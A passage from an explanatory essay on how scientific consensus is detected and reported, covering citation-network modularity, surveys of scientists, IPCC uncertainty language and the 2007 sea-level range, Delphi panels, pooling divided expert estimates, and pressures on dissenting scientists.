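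Specialists are sometimes sure of a claim well before the public hears about it. Oreskes, in *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change*, recalls that *Discover* magazine listed the emergence of a consensus on global warming among the top science stories of 2004. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change had concluded nine years earlier that there was strong evidence of a human effect on the climate.

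### Whether evidence or negotiation ends disputes

Realists about science object that disputes end mainly because evidence piles up on one side, and that Collins leaves this out. Allan Franklin, a physicist who became a historian and philosopher of science, re-examined the Weber case and argued that physicists had good reasons to reject the result. Critics had shown that their own detectors picked up artificial pulses of known energy. They also found an error in one of Weber's computer programs. And Weber had reported that his detector and another group's recorded signals at the same moments, but the recordings were about four hours apart because of a mix-up over time zones.

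Collins replied that the artificial pulses prove nothing unless real waves affect the bars in the same way. That is logically fair, but physicists did not need to negotiate over a four-hour clock error. Anyone who still defended Weber had to explain away several separate faults. Physicists did detect gravitational waves in 2015, but with instruments far more sensitive than Weber's.

Dinerstein (2025) reports in *'Scientific Consensus'* that H. Holden Thorp, the editor of the journal *Science*, would like to replace the word "consensus" with "convergence". His reason is that scientists settle questions when different studies and disciplines keep pointing to the same answer, not by a show of hands.

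The realists are probably right about most claims that have survived decades of testing, but their view is less helpful for judging a claim that researchers only recently stopped disputing. Researchers who repeated the amyloid claim had also stopped arguing about it, and someone who read only their papers could not have told whether their agreement rested on good data.

### Measuring closure through citations

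In *The temporal structure of scientific consensus formation* (2010), the sociologists Uri Shwed and Peter Bearman proposed a way to tell when a field has settled a question without asking its experts. They built on Latour's idea of the black box, a claim accepted as fact and no longer questioned. They expected authors to cite mainly their own side while a claim is in dispute, and expected those divisions to matter less once it becomes a fact. According to a summary of their research grant, reposted by Grantome, the method can appeal to both sides of the argument above. Realists can value it as unbiased, and people who distrust claims to objectivity can value it as democratic, because the public can use it without relying on experts.

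The method has five steps:

1. Search a database for papers on the question and record which of them cite which.
2. Divide the record into overlapping periods. Each is about as long as the typical age of the work that authors were citing at the time.
3. For each period, have a program sort the papers into communities, which are groups whose members cite one another more than they cite the rest.
4. Calculate how sharply the communities are separated. This quantity is the modularity.
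5. Adjust the modularity for the number of papers and plot it over time.

In its simplest form, which ignores the direction of citations, the modularity M is

M = Σ (e − a²)

where the sum runs over the communities. For each community, e is the share of all citations that link two papers inside it. Every citation has two ends, one at each paper, and a is the share of all these ends that belong to the community's papers. If authors paid no attention to communities, a share of about a² would fall inside by chance. Modularity measures how far the real share exceeds that.

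Suppose 20 papers on whether Q causes cancer at low doses contain 40 citations to one another, and ten papers take each side. In the early years, 18 citations link papers on one side, 18 link papers on the other, and 4 cross between them. For each side, the share of citations that are internal (e) is 18/40, or 0.45, and the share of all citation endpoints, citing or cited, (a) is 0.5. The modularity is therefore M = 2 × (0.45 − 0.5²) = 0.40. A decade later, a new set of 20 papers also has 40 citations, but 12 fall inside each group and 16 cross, so M drops to 2 × (0.30 − 0.5²) = 0.10.

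A real program has no information about who is on which side. One common procedure repeatedly removes the citation that lies on the largest number of shortest routes between papers, splitting the network into smaller and smaller groups, and then keeps the division with the highest modularity. Because the program searches for the best division, it will find some apparent communities even in a network linked at random. Scores also depend on network size, so researchers divide them by the natural logarithm of the number of papers. A raw score of 0.6 becomes 0.130 for 100 papers and 0.065 for 10,000.

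### Spiral, cyclical and flat patterns

In 2013, during a US Supreme Court case on same-sex marriage, Justice Antonin Scalia said that sociologists disagreed considerably about whether growing up with a same-sex couple harms children. *Scientific consensus, the law, and same sex parenting outcomes* (adams and Light, 2015) tested this claim by applying the method to 19,430 publications. Modularity was high until the mid-1980s, fell sharply until the mid-1990s and then stayed low. By this measure, researchers had stopped dividing into camps well over a decade before Scalia spoke.

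Modularity does not measure what a field agreed on, so adams and Light also read the most-cited tenth of the papers from four periods. The early papers had small samples and mixed results. Later ones separated the effect of having gay parents from that of divorce, and those from the periods ending in 2000 and 2010 overwhelmingly found no difference between children of gay parents and other children.

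The search had also returned irrelevant papers, such as studies of same-sex twins, so adams and Light repeated the analysis on smaller networks, built outward from the papers cited in court briefs and in a statement in the journal *Pediatrics*. The pattern held, but the drop came later in networks that stayed closer to those papers. The method is better at showing that a field has settled a question than at showing when it did.

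In the pattern Shwed and Bearman call a spiral, an early rivalry ends quickly and researchers move on to new questions, citing a common core as they go. Their later article, *Symmetry Is Beautiful* (2012), gives climate change research as an example, and the work on ultraviolet light and cancer followed the same course. In the cyclical pattern, researchers keep returning to an old question, as they did with smoking in the 1950s. In the flat pattern, a field keeps answering outside critics whose objections have no bearing on the science. Shwed and Bearman's example is research on autism and vaccines.

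Smoking is a difficult case for this measure. The US Surgeon General's first report on smoking and cancer came out before modularity had settled, so by this measure the declaration was early. Modularity was also high in the 1970s, which surprised the researchers. They interviewed the scientists responsible and learned that they had been working on a safer cigarette. Someone designing a safer cigarette may well accept that ordinary ones cause cancer, so the high modularity may not have reflected doubt about the original claim.

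### The missing minus signs

Jeroen Bruggeman, Vincent Traag and Justus Uitermark raised a broader version of this worry in *Detecting communities through network data* (2012). Some citations criticize the work they cite, but Shwed and Bearman count every citation as a positive link and treat the absence of citations as a sign of disagreement. Bruggeman and his colleagues adapted modularity to include negative links and found that a small proportion of them, common in science, changed the communities significantly. They also argued that communities found without separating positive from negative citations are specialized subfields, and that people in different subfields may ignore each other without disagreeing.

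In the second set of papers in the Q example, 16 citations crossed between the groups and modularity fell to 0.10. If most of those 16 were rebuttals, the two sides had begun to argue openly, and the method would wrongly count that as a step towards consensus.

Shwed and Bearman replied that the critics had misunderstood the role of communities in the procedure. They also called the proposed remedy self-defeating, because somebody has to judge which citations are hostile, and the method was meant to avoid expert judgement. Their objection to the remedy has some merit, since a partisan could easily label the citations to suit one side. But avoiding that bias doesn't stop the method from counting hostile citations as friendly, and it doesn't answer the critics' point about subfields.

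Research on HIV suggests that the point about subfields matters in practice. *Mapping Interdisciplinary Fields* tracked the modularity of articles in two HIV/AIDS journals from 1988 to 2008. Modularity rose over the whole period but dropped abruptly after the journals introduced labels resembling the names of disciplines, a change that cannot have resolved a scientific dispute. *On the Stability of Community Detection Algorithms on Longitudinal Citation Data* (2009) also warns that methods designed for friendships and other social ties may not suit citation networks, because a paper can normally cite only earlier papers.

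A lasting fall in modularity is therefore a reason to look more closely at a literature. The conclusion that adams and Light reached is convincing mainly because they then read the papers, which requires the expert judgement that Shwed and Bearman had hoped to avoid.

### Disagreement in citing sentences

Another approach is to look for disagreement in the sentences in which authors cite other work. For *Investigating disagreement in the scientific literature*, published in *eLife*, Lamers, Boyack and colleagues searched about 145 million such sentences from articles in Elsevier journals. They used 13 signal terms, such as "controversy", "contradict" and "no consensus", and searched for each one alone and near words for studies, ideas, methods or results, making 65 searches in total. Two of the researchers then read a sample from each search, usually 50 sentences, and marked whether each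 sentence expressed disagreement, either with the cited paper or within the field.

They kept the 23 searches in which both readers had accepted at least 80 per cent of the sample. These found disagreement in 0.31 per cent of citing sentences, or roughly 1 in 320. The rate differed about tenfold between broad fields:

| Field | Citing sentences that signal disagreement |
|---|---|
| Social sciences and humanities | 0.61% |
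| Biomedical and health sciences | 0.41% |
| Life and earth sciences | 0.29% |
| Physical sciences and engineering | 0.15% |
| Mathematics and computer science | 0.06% |

The overall figure greatly undercounts disagreements, because the researchers chose search phrases that rarely produced false matches over phrases that caught every case. An earlier study of a single immunology journal, which Lamers and colleagues cite, classed 2.4 per cent of references as negative. The comparison between fields is more useful, but writing habits affect it too. Humanities scholars often present an argument by contrasting it with someone else's, and in political science the search for "debate" also picked up sentences about debates in political parties.

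Within the life and earth sciences, disagreement was especially common among researchers who study the distant past, such as palaeontologists. They cannot easily run experiments, so they argue over competing reconstructions based on limited evidence. This fits the realist view that disputes last longer where decisive evidence is hard to get. Many claims about risk are also hard to test by experiment, because they concern disasters that have not happened.

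Lamers and colleagues also counted citations to nearly 110,000 papers in the year after another author first cited each one in a sentence about disagreement. The papers received 3.03 citations on average, against 3.08 for other papers with the same citation record. Researchers did not stop citing papers that had become controversial, which supports Bruggeman and his colleagues' doubt that two groups disagree when they don't cite each other.

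### Asking scientists directly

Surveys avoid the need to infer opinions from citations. They can also reach people who have never written about a dispute or signed a petition, but it is hard to get enough of the right people to answer.

The philosopher Peter Vickers, who has proposed 95 per cent agreement as part of a test for established facts, worked with colleagues on a way to survey scientists quickly and repeatedly. *Development of a novel methodology for ascertaining scientific opinion* describes the trial. A coordinator at each institution in their network emails the scientists there, who rate their agreement with a single statement on a five-point scale. This takes about ten seconds. In June 2023 the group invited 20,085 scientists at 30 institutions in 12 countries to respond to the statement that science has put it beyond reasonable doubt that a virus causes COVID-19, and 6,807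 (34 per cent) answered.

The researchers regard that as a high response rate, but the survey could still misstate the level of agreement. Suppose that 95 per cent of those who answered such a survey agreed with the statement. If only half of the people who ignored the email agreed, the true figure would be 65 per cent. The difference between the survey result and the true figure is likely to be smaller on a question as uncontroversial as the cause of COVID-19, but it could be large for a dispute in which people fear the consequences of answering.

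Most scientists at a university are also far from the core set on any given question. A survey of all of them measures how widely a claim is accepted across science, but if Collins was right, they may be more certain of it than the few who ran the tests. Researchers can reduce this problem by reporting specialists' answers separately.

The wording of a survey question also affects what its answers show. *How Scientists View Vaccine Hesitancy* reports a survey that asked scientists how much controversy there is among scientists over the value of approved vaccines. Only 27 per cent said none at all, 51 per cent said not very much, and 22 per cent saw at least some. This does not mean that 22 per cent of scientists doubt the vaccines, since a scientist who is certain that they work could still report that colleagues are arguing. Respondents in public health were more likely than biologists to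 see a controversy.

### Young fields

All of these methods work best in an established field with a large journal literature. They work less well when a question is only a few years old and people discuss it mostly in blog posts and preprints, which are papers released before peer review. Much AI risk research appears this way.

Citation network analysis needs a lot of papers. Adams and Light left out the periods ending before 1977 because there were so few publications that a handful could swing the modularity score. In the early Q literature of 20 papers, one review that cites five papers from each side would lower modularity from 0.40 to about 0.32, although nobody had changed their mind. A search of a journal database would also miss blog posts. If a claim's critics mostly write blogs, the papers in the database could look united because the critics are missing.

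The cue phrases come from journal prose. A blogger is more likely to write "I don't buy this" than "our findings contradict those of earlier studies", and may link to the other post without a formal citation. Lamers and colleagues acknowledge that their method misses disagreement in conferences, books, social media and conversation. To apply it to preprints and posts, researchers would have to build a new list of phrases and check it by hand before trusting the rates.

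Researchers have often used surveys to study opinion on AI, partly because surveys do not depend on where people publish. But a survey needs a list of people to ask. Vickers's coordinators write to scientists at their own institutions, so a network of universities would miss independent researchers and company staff. Inviting everyone in neighbouring fields would bring in many people who have barely thought about the question. If only people who have written about the risk were invited, the survey would favour those who took it seriously enough to study it and leave out anyone who looked at the arguments briefly and dismissed them.

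## How panels and officials turn expert opinion into one statement

Governments often have to act before experts agree, so they ask a panel of experts to report what is known. The panel reduces many opinions to a few sentences that a minister can read aloud. In the process, its members and sponsors make several choices, each of which can remove something the public needed to know.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which two United Nations bodies founded in 1988, is the best-documented example. Every five to seven years it assesses existing research in three volumes, which cover the physical science, the effects of climate change and ways to limit it. It does no research of its own. Governments have since backed similar efforts on AI, including the International AI Safety Report and a United Nations scientific panel.

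### From many opinions to a public sentence

Governments nominate most IPCC authors, and the scientists who lead the working groups choose among the nominees for both expertise and a spread of countries. Hulme points out in *Scientific Consensus-seeking* that these aims can conflict. He also cites an experiment by Raphael Silberzahn and colleagues in which similarly qualified groups reached quite different conclusions from the same evidence. A panel with other members might therefore have written a different report, and readers cannot tell how different.

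Someone also has to frame the question. "How much will the sea rise according to current models?" has a more definite answer than "How high could the sea rise?", but a coastal planner needs to know the second. Governments approve the outline of each IPCC report before writing starts, and opinions that fall outside the outline, or between two chapters, may never reach a draft.

The IPCC (2018) gives separate tasks to lead authors, contributing authors, expert reviewers, review editors and government contacts in its rules of procedure. The authors work mainly from published research and to a fixed deadline, so the newest results can arrive too late to include. Co-authors who disagree have to find wording they can all accept, which may be the weakest claim any of them would make. They sometimes leave out a contentious point to get the main message across, as IEEE Spectrum noted in an interview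 with Michael Oppenheimer, a Princeton geoscientist and IPCC lead author.

Few officials read the chapters, and most rely on the Summary for Policymakers, a short document that government delegates and scientists approve line by line. A delegate who dislikes a sentence can withhold approval until the authors soften it. The rules allow formal minority reports, but Hulme notes that hardly anyone uses them. The IPCC's 2007 *Summary for Policymakers* cites the relevant chapter sections in curly brackets, so readers can find the missing detail.

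Publicity for a panel's report tends to inflate the number of experts behind its findings. In November 2007 the IPCC advertised more than 2,500 expert reviewers, 800 contributing authors and 450 lead authors. Two years later Kevin Rudd, the Australian prime minister, said its findings were the conclusion of 4,000 scientists. But reviewers comment on drafts without endorsing the final text, and most authors work on a single chapter, so far fewer people had weighed any particular finding. John Houghton had been more careful in his foreword to the IPCC's first scientific volume in 1990, which mentioned a minority of opinions that the authors could not accommodate.

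### Confidence and likelihood

The IPCC uses a fixed vocabulary so that uncertainty is not lost as the text gets shorter. Its *Comparison of AR4 and AR5 Approaches* (2017) records that the working groups used this vocabulary differently in 2007. The physical scientists mostly stated likelihoods, while the group assessing the effects of climate change combined likelihood with confidence. For the next report, *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) set out a common system with two separate scales.

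Likelihood is the probability of an event or outcome:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

Confidence is a judgement about how well founded a finding is. The assessment team rates the evidence as limited, medium or robust and the agreement among experts as low, medium or high. It then chooses one of five confidence levels, from very low to very high. More evidence and more agreement both support a higher level.

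A coin shows why the scales need to be separate. If someone has tossed it 10,000 times and seen about 5,000 heads, the next toss is about as likely as not to come up heads, and we can be very confident of that. If the coin is bent and nobody has tossed it, someone might also say 50 per cent, but only because they have no idea. Mastrandrea and colleagues tell authors to describe the state of the evidence in the second case rather than use "about as likely as not".

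The rating for agreement does not show how the experts came to agree, and it would be high even if most of them had followed a few early verdicts, as in an informational cascade. Mastrandrea and colleagues saw a similar danger in author teams, which tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it. They suggested that members write down their own assessments of the uncertainty before any discussion. Publishing those first assessments would preserve the kind of information that the three engineers lost when they averaged their estimates for the dam, but the guidance does not ask teams to do so.

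Mastrandrea and colleagues also encouraged authors to report on the tails, the unlikely outcomes at either extreme, because these can matter a great deal if the damage would be large or irreversible. Three years earlier, IPCC authors had argued publicly over the panel's treatment of one such outcome.

### The 2007 sea-level range

The West Antarctic ice sheet holds enough ice to raise the sea by about 5 metres. In 2001 the IPCC judged it very unlikely that rapid changes in the ice sheets would speed up sea-level rise during the 21st century. In its next report, the IPCC (2007) explained that observations from Antarctica and Greenland had since reopened the question. In early 2002, for example, a large part of the Larsen B ice shelf broke up within weeks, and the glaciers behind it began to flow faster into the ocean. The available computer models could not reproduce such events.

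Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues, in *Climate change prediction* (2013), describe four options that the panel's authors had. They could use the models and explain the models' faults, present several rough estimates made by simpler methods, or publish a figure without the uncertain part and call it a probable lower bound. They chose the fourth option, which was to assume that the ice would keep flowing at its recent rate and make no forecast of any change.

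The IPCC (2007) chapter gave these figures for the scenario with the highest emissions:

| Source of sea-level rise by the 2090s | Metres |
|---|---|
| Expansion of sea water as it warms | 0.17 to 0.41 |
| Glaciers and ice caps | 0.08 to 0.17 |
| Greenland, snowfall and surface melting | 0.02 to 0.12 |
| Antarctica, snowfall and surface melting | −0.14 to −0.03 |
| Published total | 0.26 to 0.59 |
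| Extra ice flow if it increases with warming (not in the total) | −0.01 to 0.17 |

The first four rows do not add up to the total, partly because the total also includes ice flow at its 1993–2003 rate. Adding the last row would have raised the upper end from 0.59 to 0.76 metres. The panel wrote that it could not judge how likely this was, and left the row out.

The published range for sea-level rise across all the scenarios was 18 to 59 centimetres. This range excluded future rapid changes in ice flow, as stated in the column heading of the summary table, and the IPCC's *Projected climate change and its impacts* warned readers not to treat the top figures as upper bounds. But the 2001 report had given a range of 9 to 88 centimetres, so the upper figure had fallen while scientists were becoming less sure about the ice.

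Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues (2007), in *The Limits of Consensus*, argued that the IPCC's emphasis on consensus drew attention to the expected outcome and away from the extremes. In extracts that the news site Grist reprinted, they said that caveats in the chapters were often cryptic or missing in the summaries, so policymakers focused on the numbers. They thought the IPCC could have used observed trends, or a formal survey of specialists, to explore how much ice sheets might add to sea-level rise. They also recalled that assessments of the ozone layer had generally played down a gap in the chemical models until scientists reported the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985. They proposed fewer full assessments and more short reports on particular dangers, perhaps by competing teams.

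Several of the report's leading authors, including Alley and the co-chair, Susan Solomon, objected in *A closer look at the IPCC report* (2008). They called parts of the criticism misleading and pointed to the warnings in the summary. Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues replied in *Response* (2008) that people were already quoting the maximum of 59 centimetres without any qualification. Solomon and her colleagues were right that the text was accurate, but the critics had the stronger argument, because a summary is for readers who will not study the caveats and who could easily take 59 centimetres for the worst case.

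For *The rapid disintegration of projections* (2012), O'Reilly, Oreskes and Oppenheimer interviewed people involved to find out why the forecast had disappeared. New data were the main cause, but the choice of authors and the arrangement of chapters had added to the uncertainty. The interviewees never mentioned pressure to reach a consensus. A different working group in the same assessment did publish a range for the ice sheets' long-term contribution, along with its confidence in that range. The climate scientist Judith Curry, a frequent critic of the IPCC, also found no misconduct. In *On the rapid disintegration of projections* (2012), she blamed overconfidence in the 2001 report and a failure in 2007 to explain what had changed.

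The IPCC later came closer to what the critics wanted. Its 2021 summary gave a likely range for sea-level rise and added that, with very high emissions, a rise approaching 2 metres by 2100 could not be ruled out. It attached low confidence to that figure.

### Whether assessments err towards caution

Brysse and colleagues argued that the sea-level case was part of a pattern of climate scientists leaning towards the less alarming estimate, which they called "erring on the side of least drama". They compared past forecasts with later measurements. The IPCC's 2001 report predicted that the sea would rise by less than 2 millimetres a year on average, but it rose by 3.3 millimetres a year between 1993 and 2006. Summer sea ice in the Arctic also shrank faster than the models had predicted.

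They conceded some counterexamples. The IPCC's first report, in 1990, predicted more warming than occurred, and its 2007 statements about hurricanes were somewhat stronger than those of a later panel of ten specialists. The temperature forecasts in later IPCC reports were roughly correct.

The evidence for a general bias is therefore moderate. It comes from a few quantities over short periods, and the comparisons share much of their data. Some of the fast sea-level rise may also have been temporary, since the IPCC's 2007 chapter estimated that natural variation could account for about 1 millimetre a year of the rise between 1993 and 2003. Oppenheimer co-wrote the 2007 criticism, the interview study and this paper, so the three are not independent confirmations.

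Drawing partly on interviews, Brysse and colleagues argued that the pattern arises because scientists value restraint and critics punish false alarms more visibly than missed dangers. In February 1992, NASA scientists warned that an ozone hole might open over the Arctic that spring. The late winter was warmer than expected, no hole formed, and newspapers accused the agency of crying wolf. A spokesman then said NASA would issue no further press release until it had a complete story. Jonathan Shanklin, one of the discoverers of the Antarctic ozone hole, told the interviewers that scientists' best guesses for many climate outcomes had been worse than those in the IPCC reports.

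James Hansen, a climate scientist at NASA, had noticed something similar in an earlier dispute (Hansen 2007). When John Mercer warned in 1978 that the West Antarctic ice sheet could disintegrate, colleagues seemed to give more authority to those who called his paper alarmist. This is one participant's impression, but it fits the interviews.

If fear of blame explains the caution, it could lead other panels to overstate a danger. Officials who expect more blame for missing a danger than for overstating it have a reason to sound the alarm, as some American officials did in the swine flu decision of 1976. Which way a panel errs may depend on which mistake its members have recently seen punished.

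### The defence of the IPCC as a well-run collaboration

Pham (2020) argues in *Consensus and Collaboration in Contemporary Scientific Practice* that the IPCC's consensus is collaborative, because its authors divide up the work, depend on one another's expertise and agree on a joint position. She thinks people on both sides of the public argument have judged the IPCC by the wrong standard, because they treat consensus as a tally of individual opinions, which she calls aggregative. Sceptics list scientists who disagree with the IPCC, while defenders such as Naomi Oreskes count papers. In 2004 Oreskes found that none of 928 abstracts on climate change challenged the view that humans are causing it.

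As in large physics experiments, no single IPCC author can check the whole result, so Pham proposes judging the collaboration itself. A good collaboration gives members fair credit, treats them with respect, holds its leaders accountable and lets people take grievances to someone outside the group. She concludes that the IPCC broadly meets these conditions, with room for improvement, and that this is a good reason to trust its position on human-caused warming.

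Pham is right that a list of dissenters reveals little about a report written this way. Her conditions also guard against some failures, such as a senior author overruling a junior one. But they mainly concern how the members treat each other. The sea-level team could have met all four and still published 18 to 59 centimetres. A well-run process makes it more likely that the text reflects what the team decided, but readers still need to know what the text left out.

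### Consensus conferences and Delphi rounds

Some organizers avoid years of drafting by convening a panel for a few days. From 1977 to 2013, the US National Institutes of Health held consensus conferences on medical questions such as when to use a treatment. A panel chosen for its neutrality listened to specialists in public, withdrew to write a statement, often working through the night, and then presented it to the press.

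The philosopher Miriam Solomon studied these conferences and argued that most took place after researchers had already largely agreed. In her view, they did more to publicize a conclusion and lend it authority than to reach one. Pham also reports Solomon's broader worry about groupthink, in which people give in to pressure to conform. The risk seems especially high when panel members are tired and have a press conference the next morning.

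In *Three Criteria for Consensus Conferences*, Jacob Stegenga, another philosopher, proposed that a conference should consider all the available evidence, judge it by several relevant standards, and bring the members' assessments closer together. He thought conferences could readily meet the first two criteria but would find the third harder, because experts can weigh the same varied evidence in different ways. If two panels would reach different verdicts on the same studies, agreement within one of them is weak evidence that its verdict is correct.

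In the Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, experts answer a questionnaire separately and anonymously. The organizers send back a summary of everyone's estimates, usually with the reasons, and the experts may then revise their own. The process repeats for a set number of rounds or until the answers stop changing. A junior expert can contradict a famous one without knowing it, and anyone can change position without public embarrassment. Researchers have used the method on many forecasting questions, including the risks of AI.

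Anonymity removes one kind of pressure, but experts can still move towards the group's average. In an early RAND trial, seven experts estimated how many atomic bombs it would take to cut American munitions output by a given amount. Their answers differed a hundredfold at first and roughly twofold after several rounds. The trial showed that the method produces agreement, but nobody could check whether the estimates were accurate. Some experts may have learned from the others' reasons, while others may have just moved towards the middle, as in the averaging model.

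A conference is better when members need to question each other, for instance to find out that two of them mean different things by "toxic". Delphi rounds are better when a senior member would otherwise dominate. A panel can also combine the methods by collecting private estimates, holding an open discussion, and then collecting private estimates again.

### Masked disagreement

Experts sometimes hide their differences. *Masking Disagreement among Experts*, by the philosopher John Beatty, describes a 1950s panel of American geneticists who had to recommend a maximum acceptable dose of radiation. They disagreed, but they worried that an open split would damage their authority. Beatty argues that a member can honestly sign a statement that hides disagreement, because signing it means accepting it as the panel's position, not believing it. The public usually assumes that the members believe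 what they signed.

Beatty objects that people outside the panel may need to know about the disagreement, because they have to live with the decision. Hulme, summarizing later work by Beatty and Alfred Moore, adds that requiring consensus can push experts to protect the group's standing by agreeing too early. Other writers he cites suggest that scientific panels vote, or publish minority opinions as courts do. A court's ruling is binding even when some judges dissent, and readers can see which argument lost.

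Defenders of joint statements reply that a divided report gives no guidance. A minister who receives five opinions can pick the most convenient one, and a lobbyist can use any dissent as a reason for delay. Bert Bolin, the IPCC's first chairman, wanted to bring order to what he saw as chaos in the public understanding of climate science. Even Oppenheimer and colleagues credit the consensus in the 1990 report with helping to start negotiations on the United Nations climate convention.

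This reply is strongest when a panel agrees on the main point and differs over details that would not change the decision, and much weaker when the members disagree about the size of the danger. A panel can also give guidance without agreeing on a single estimate. The toxicologists in the Q example could all have signed a recommendation to clean the water and printed both estimates beneath it, since both were above the regulators' limit. If one estimate had been above the limit and the other below, a joint statement would have hidden the one fact the official's choice depended on.

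### Combining a divided panel's estimates

Combining expert opinions can hide a disagreement even when nobody intends it. Suppose ten experts estimate the chance that a dangerous virus will escape from a planned city laboratory within 20 years. Five say 20 per cent and five say 0.1 per cent. The mayor wants one number, and the city will move the laboratory elsewhere if the chance is above 5 per cent.

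The arithmetic mean is (20 + 0.1)/2, or about 10 per cent. Another common method takes the geometric mean of the odds. The odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not, which gives 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 for the first group and about 0.001 for the second. The geometric mean of two numbers is the square root of their product, here √(0.25 × 0.001), or about 0.016. Converted back into a probability, that is 0.016/1.016, or about 1.6 per cent. The mayor should move the laboratory if the probability is 10 per cent, but not if it is 1.6 per cent.

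If exactly one group is right and the mayor has no idea which, the arithmetic mean gives the correct chance of an escape, about 10 per cent. The geometric mean of odds handles new evidence more consistently. Suppose an inspection finds a fault that is four times as common in laboratories that later have an escape as in those that don't, so everyone should multiply their odds by four. The geometric method gives 6 per cent whether the experts update before the averaging or the mayor updates afterwards. The arithmetic mean gives 25 per cent if the experts update first and 31 per cent if the mayor updates afterwards.

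The geometric mean is also very sensitive to extreme confidence. If the second group had said 0.001 per cent, the arithmetic mean would still be about 10 per cent, but the geometric mean would fall from 1.6 to 0.16 per cent. If just one member said zero, the geometric mean would be zero, regardless of the other nine estimates.

Describing the probability in words can hide the split even more than averaging does. On the IPCC's scale, 20 per cent and 0.1 per cent both count as "unlikely", so all ten experts could sign a statement that an escape is unlikely even though their estimates differ by a factor of 200.

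No expert on the panel believes 10 per cent or 1.6 per cent. The mayor would have received the same arithmetic mean if all ten had said 10 per cent, but when the panel is divided, the split probably depends on one question, such as whether the air filters would keep working during a power cut. A test of the filters might change the estimates of half the panel. The panel should therefore publish both groups' estimates, the number of members in each group and their reasons, so that the mayor can order the test before she decides where to build.

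## How dissenting experts are treated, and which dissent deserves an answer

A panel can report its members' disagreements only if they are willing to state them. Some may keep quiet for fear of losing jobs or grants, like the silent doubters Mill described. How a field treats dissenters therefore affects how strong its agreement is as evidence. But some dissenters are wrong, and some work for companies with an interest in delay, so researchers also have to decide whom to answer.

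### Ways of discouraging dissent

Clark, Jussim and colleagues (2023), in *Prosocial motives underlie scientific censorship by scientists*, define scientific censorship as an attempt to stop an idea from reaching an audience for reasons other than poor quality. They call it hard censorship when someone in authority blocks the idea, as when an editor refuses a sound paper on moral grounds, and soft censorship when colleagues use social penalties such as ostracism. Their article reviews other people's studies and surveys and contains no new data.

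The best experimental evidence concerns peer review. According to Clark and colleagues, reviewers judge research more favourably when its findings match their own beliefs. They are also more likely to reject a paper under an unknown name than the identical paper under a famous one. In another experiment, university ethics boards received proposals that differed only in the group to be studied. The boards rejected studies of discrimination against white men more often than studies of discrimination against women and minorities. They gave respectable reasons, such as small samples, but did not apply them consistently. Nobody could have detected this inconsistency from a single rejection letter, so a scientist whose weak paper deserved rejection may sincerely believe that reviewers censored it.

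Funding is harder to study because most grant applications fail anyway, and any rejected applicant can suspect bias. The evidence on panel membership is little more than individual cases, since organizers rarely publish the names of people they considered and left out.

Employers have sometimes punished dissenters who were right. When the Israeli scientist Dan Shechtman reported in the 1980s that he had found a crystal whose pattern never repeats, the head of his research group told him to leave. He won the Nobel Prize for the discovery in 2011. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, an American free-speech group cited by Clark and colleagues, counted 486 cases between 2000 and June 2023 in which people tried to get scholars punished for their teaching or research. That is about 21 a year in a country with more than a million academics, but the count includes only cases that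 became public. In a national survey of American faculty, between 4 and 11 per cent said that their institution had disciplined them or threatened to. Outside universities, employees may also have signed contracts that restrict criticism, as some former staff of AI companies have.

Warnings about reputation seem to be more common than formal discipline. In the same survey, 34 per cent of faculty said peers had pressed them to avoid controversial research. The economist Roland Fryer has said that before he published a study that found no racial difference in police shootings, colleagues told him it would ruin his career.

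Surveys are almost the only source on self-censorship, and their results depend heavily on the question. A quarter of the American faculty said they were very or extremely likely to censor themselves in academic publications. The figure rises to 91 per cent when it includes those who were at least somewhat likely to do so in publications, meetings or presentations, or on social media, though a good deal of that must be ordinary tact. In a 2023 survey in New Zealand, 53 per cent of academics said they were not free to state controversial opinions. After critics pointed out that very few people had answered it, Clark, al-Gharbi and colleagues agreed in *Reply to Darlow and Gray* (2024) that the true rate could be higher or lower.

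Self-reports also cannot show whether the withheld opinions were well founded, or whether colleagues would have punished anyone for voicing them. In one survey of 468 American psychology professors, those who believed that certain taboo conclusions were true reported more self-censorship than those who did not, which suggests a bias in what the public hears. But many of the taboos concerned race and sex, so the survey is weak evidence about how often toxicologists or engineers hide their doubts about a hazard.

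### Why scientists censor one another

Clark and colleagues argue that those who censor research are often scientists with good intentions. A department head may warn a young colleague off a subject to protect the colleague's career. A reviewer may recommend rejecting a sound paper on a rare vaccine side effect for fear that parents will refuse the vaccine. In support, Clark and colleagues report that people favour censorship more when they overestimate how harmfully others will react to research. They also cite 64 cases in which academics targeted a colleague's scholarship, nearly all involving concerns about harm.

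This evidence shows the reasons people give, which may not be their real reasons. Few reviewers would admit to rejecting a paper because it threatened their own work, and some may not know that this influenced them. Clark and colleagues recognize the problem and propose a test that does not rely on stated motives. Researchers would send journals manuscripts with identical methods and opposite results, and compare the rejection rates. The test would detect a double standard but not the motive behind it.

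If reviewers block most of the sound papers that report a side effect, doctors who read the journals will underestimate it, even if the reviewers mean well. The official who saw only the studies a lobbyist had selected was misled in much the same way.

### What happens after a leading scientist dies

Outsiders may also stay away from a subject without anyone threatening them. The physicist Max Planck remarked that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, tested a version of this idea on biomedical research. They identified 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active, at a median age of 61. For each paper that one of these scientists led in the last five years of life, they used a program to collect the papers most similar to it in title,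 abstract and subject keywords. They treated each collection as a subfield, which gave them 3,076.

Research topics tend to decline with age whether or not anyone dies, so the economists used 31,142 subfields led by eminent scientists who were still alive as a comparison. They matched subfields using the original paper's journal, year, citations and number of authors, and the scientist's age. They then compared the change after each death with the change in the matched subfields, a method called difference-in-differences. As an invented example, suppose outsiders' output falls from 10 papers a year to 9.5 after a death, but from 10 to 8.75 in the matched subfields. The estimated effect of the death is an increase of about 8.6 per cent (9.5 divided by 8.75).

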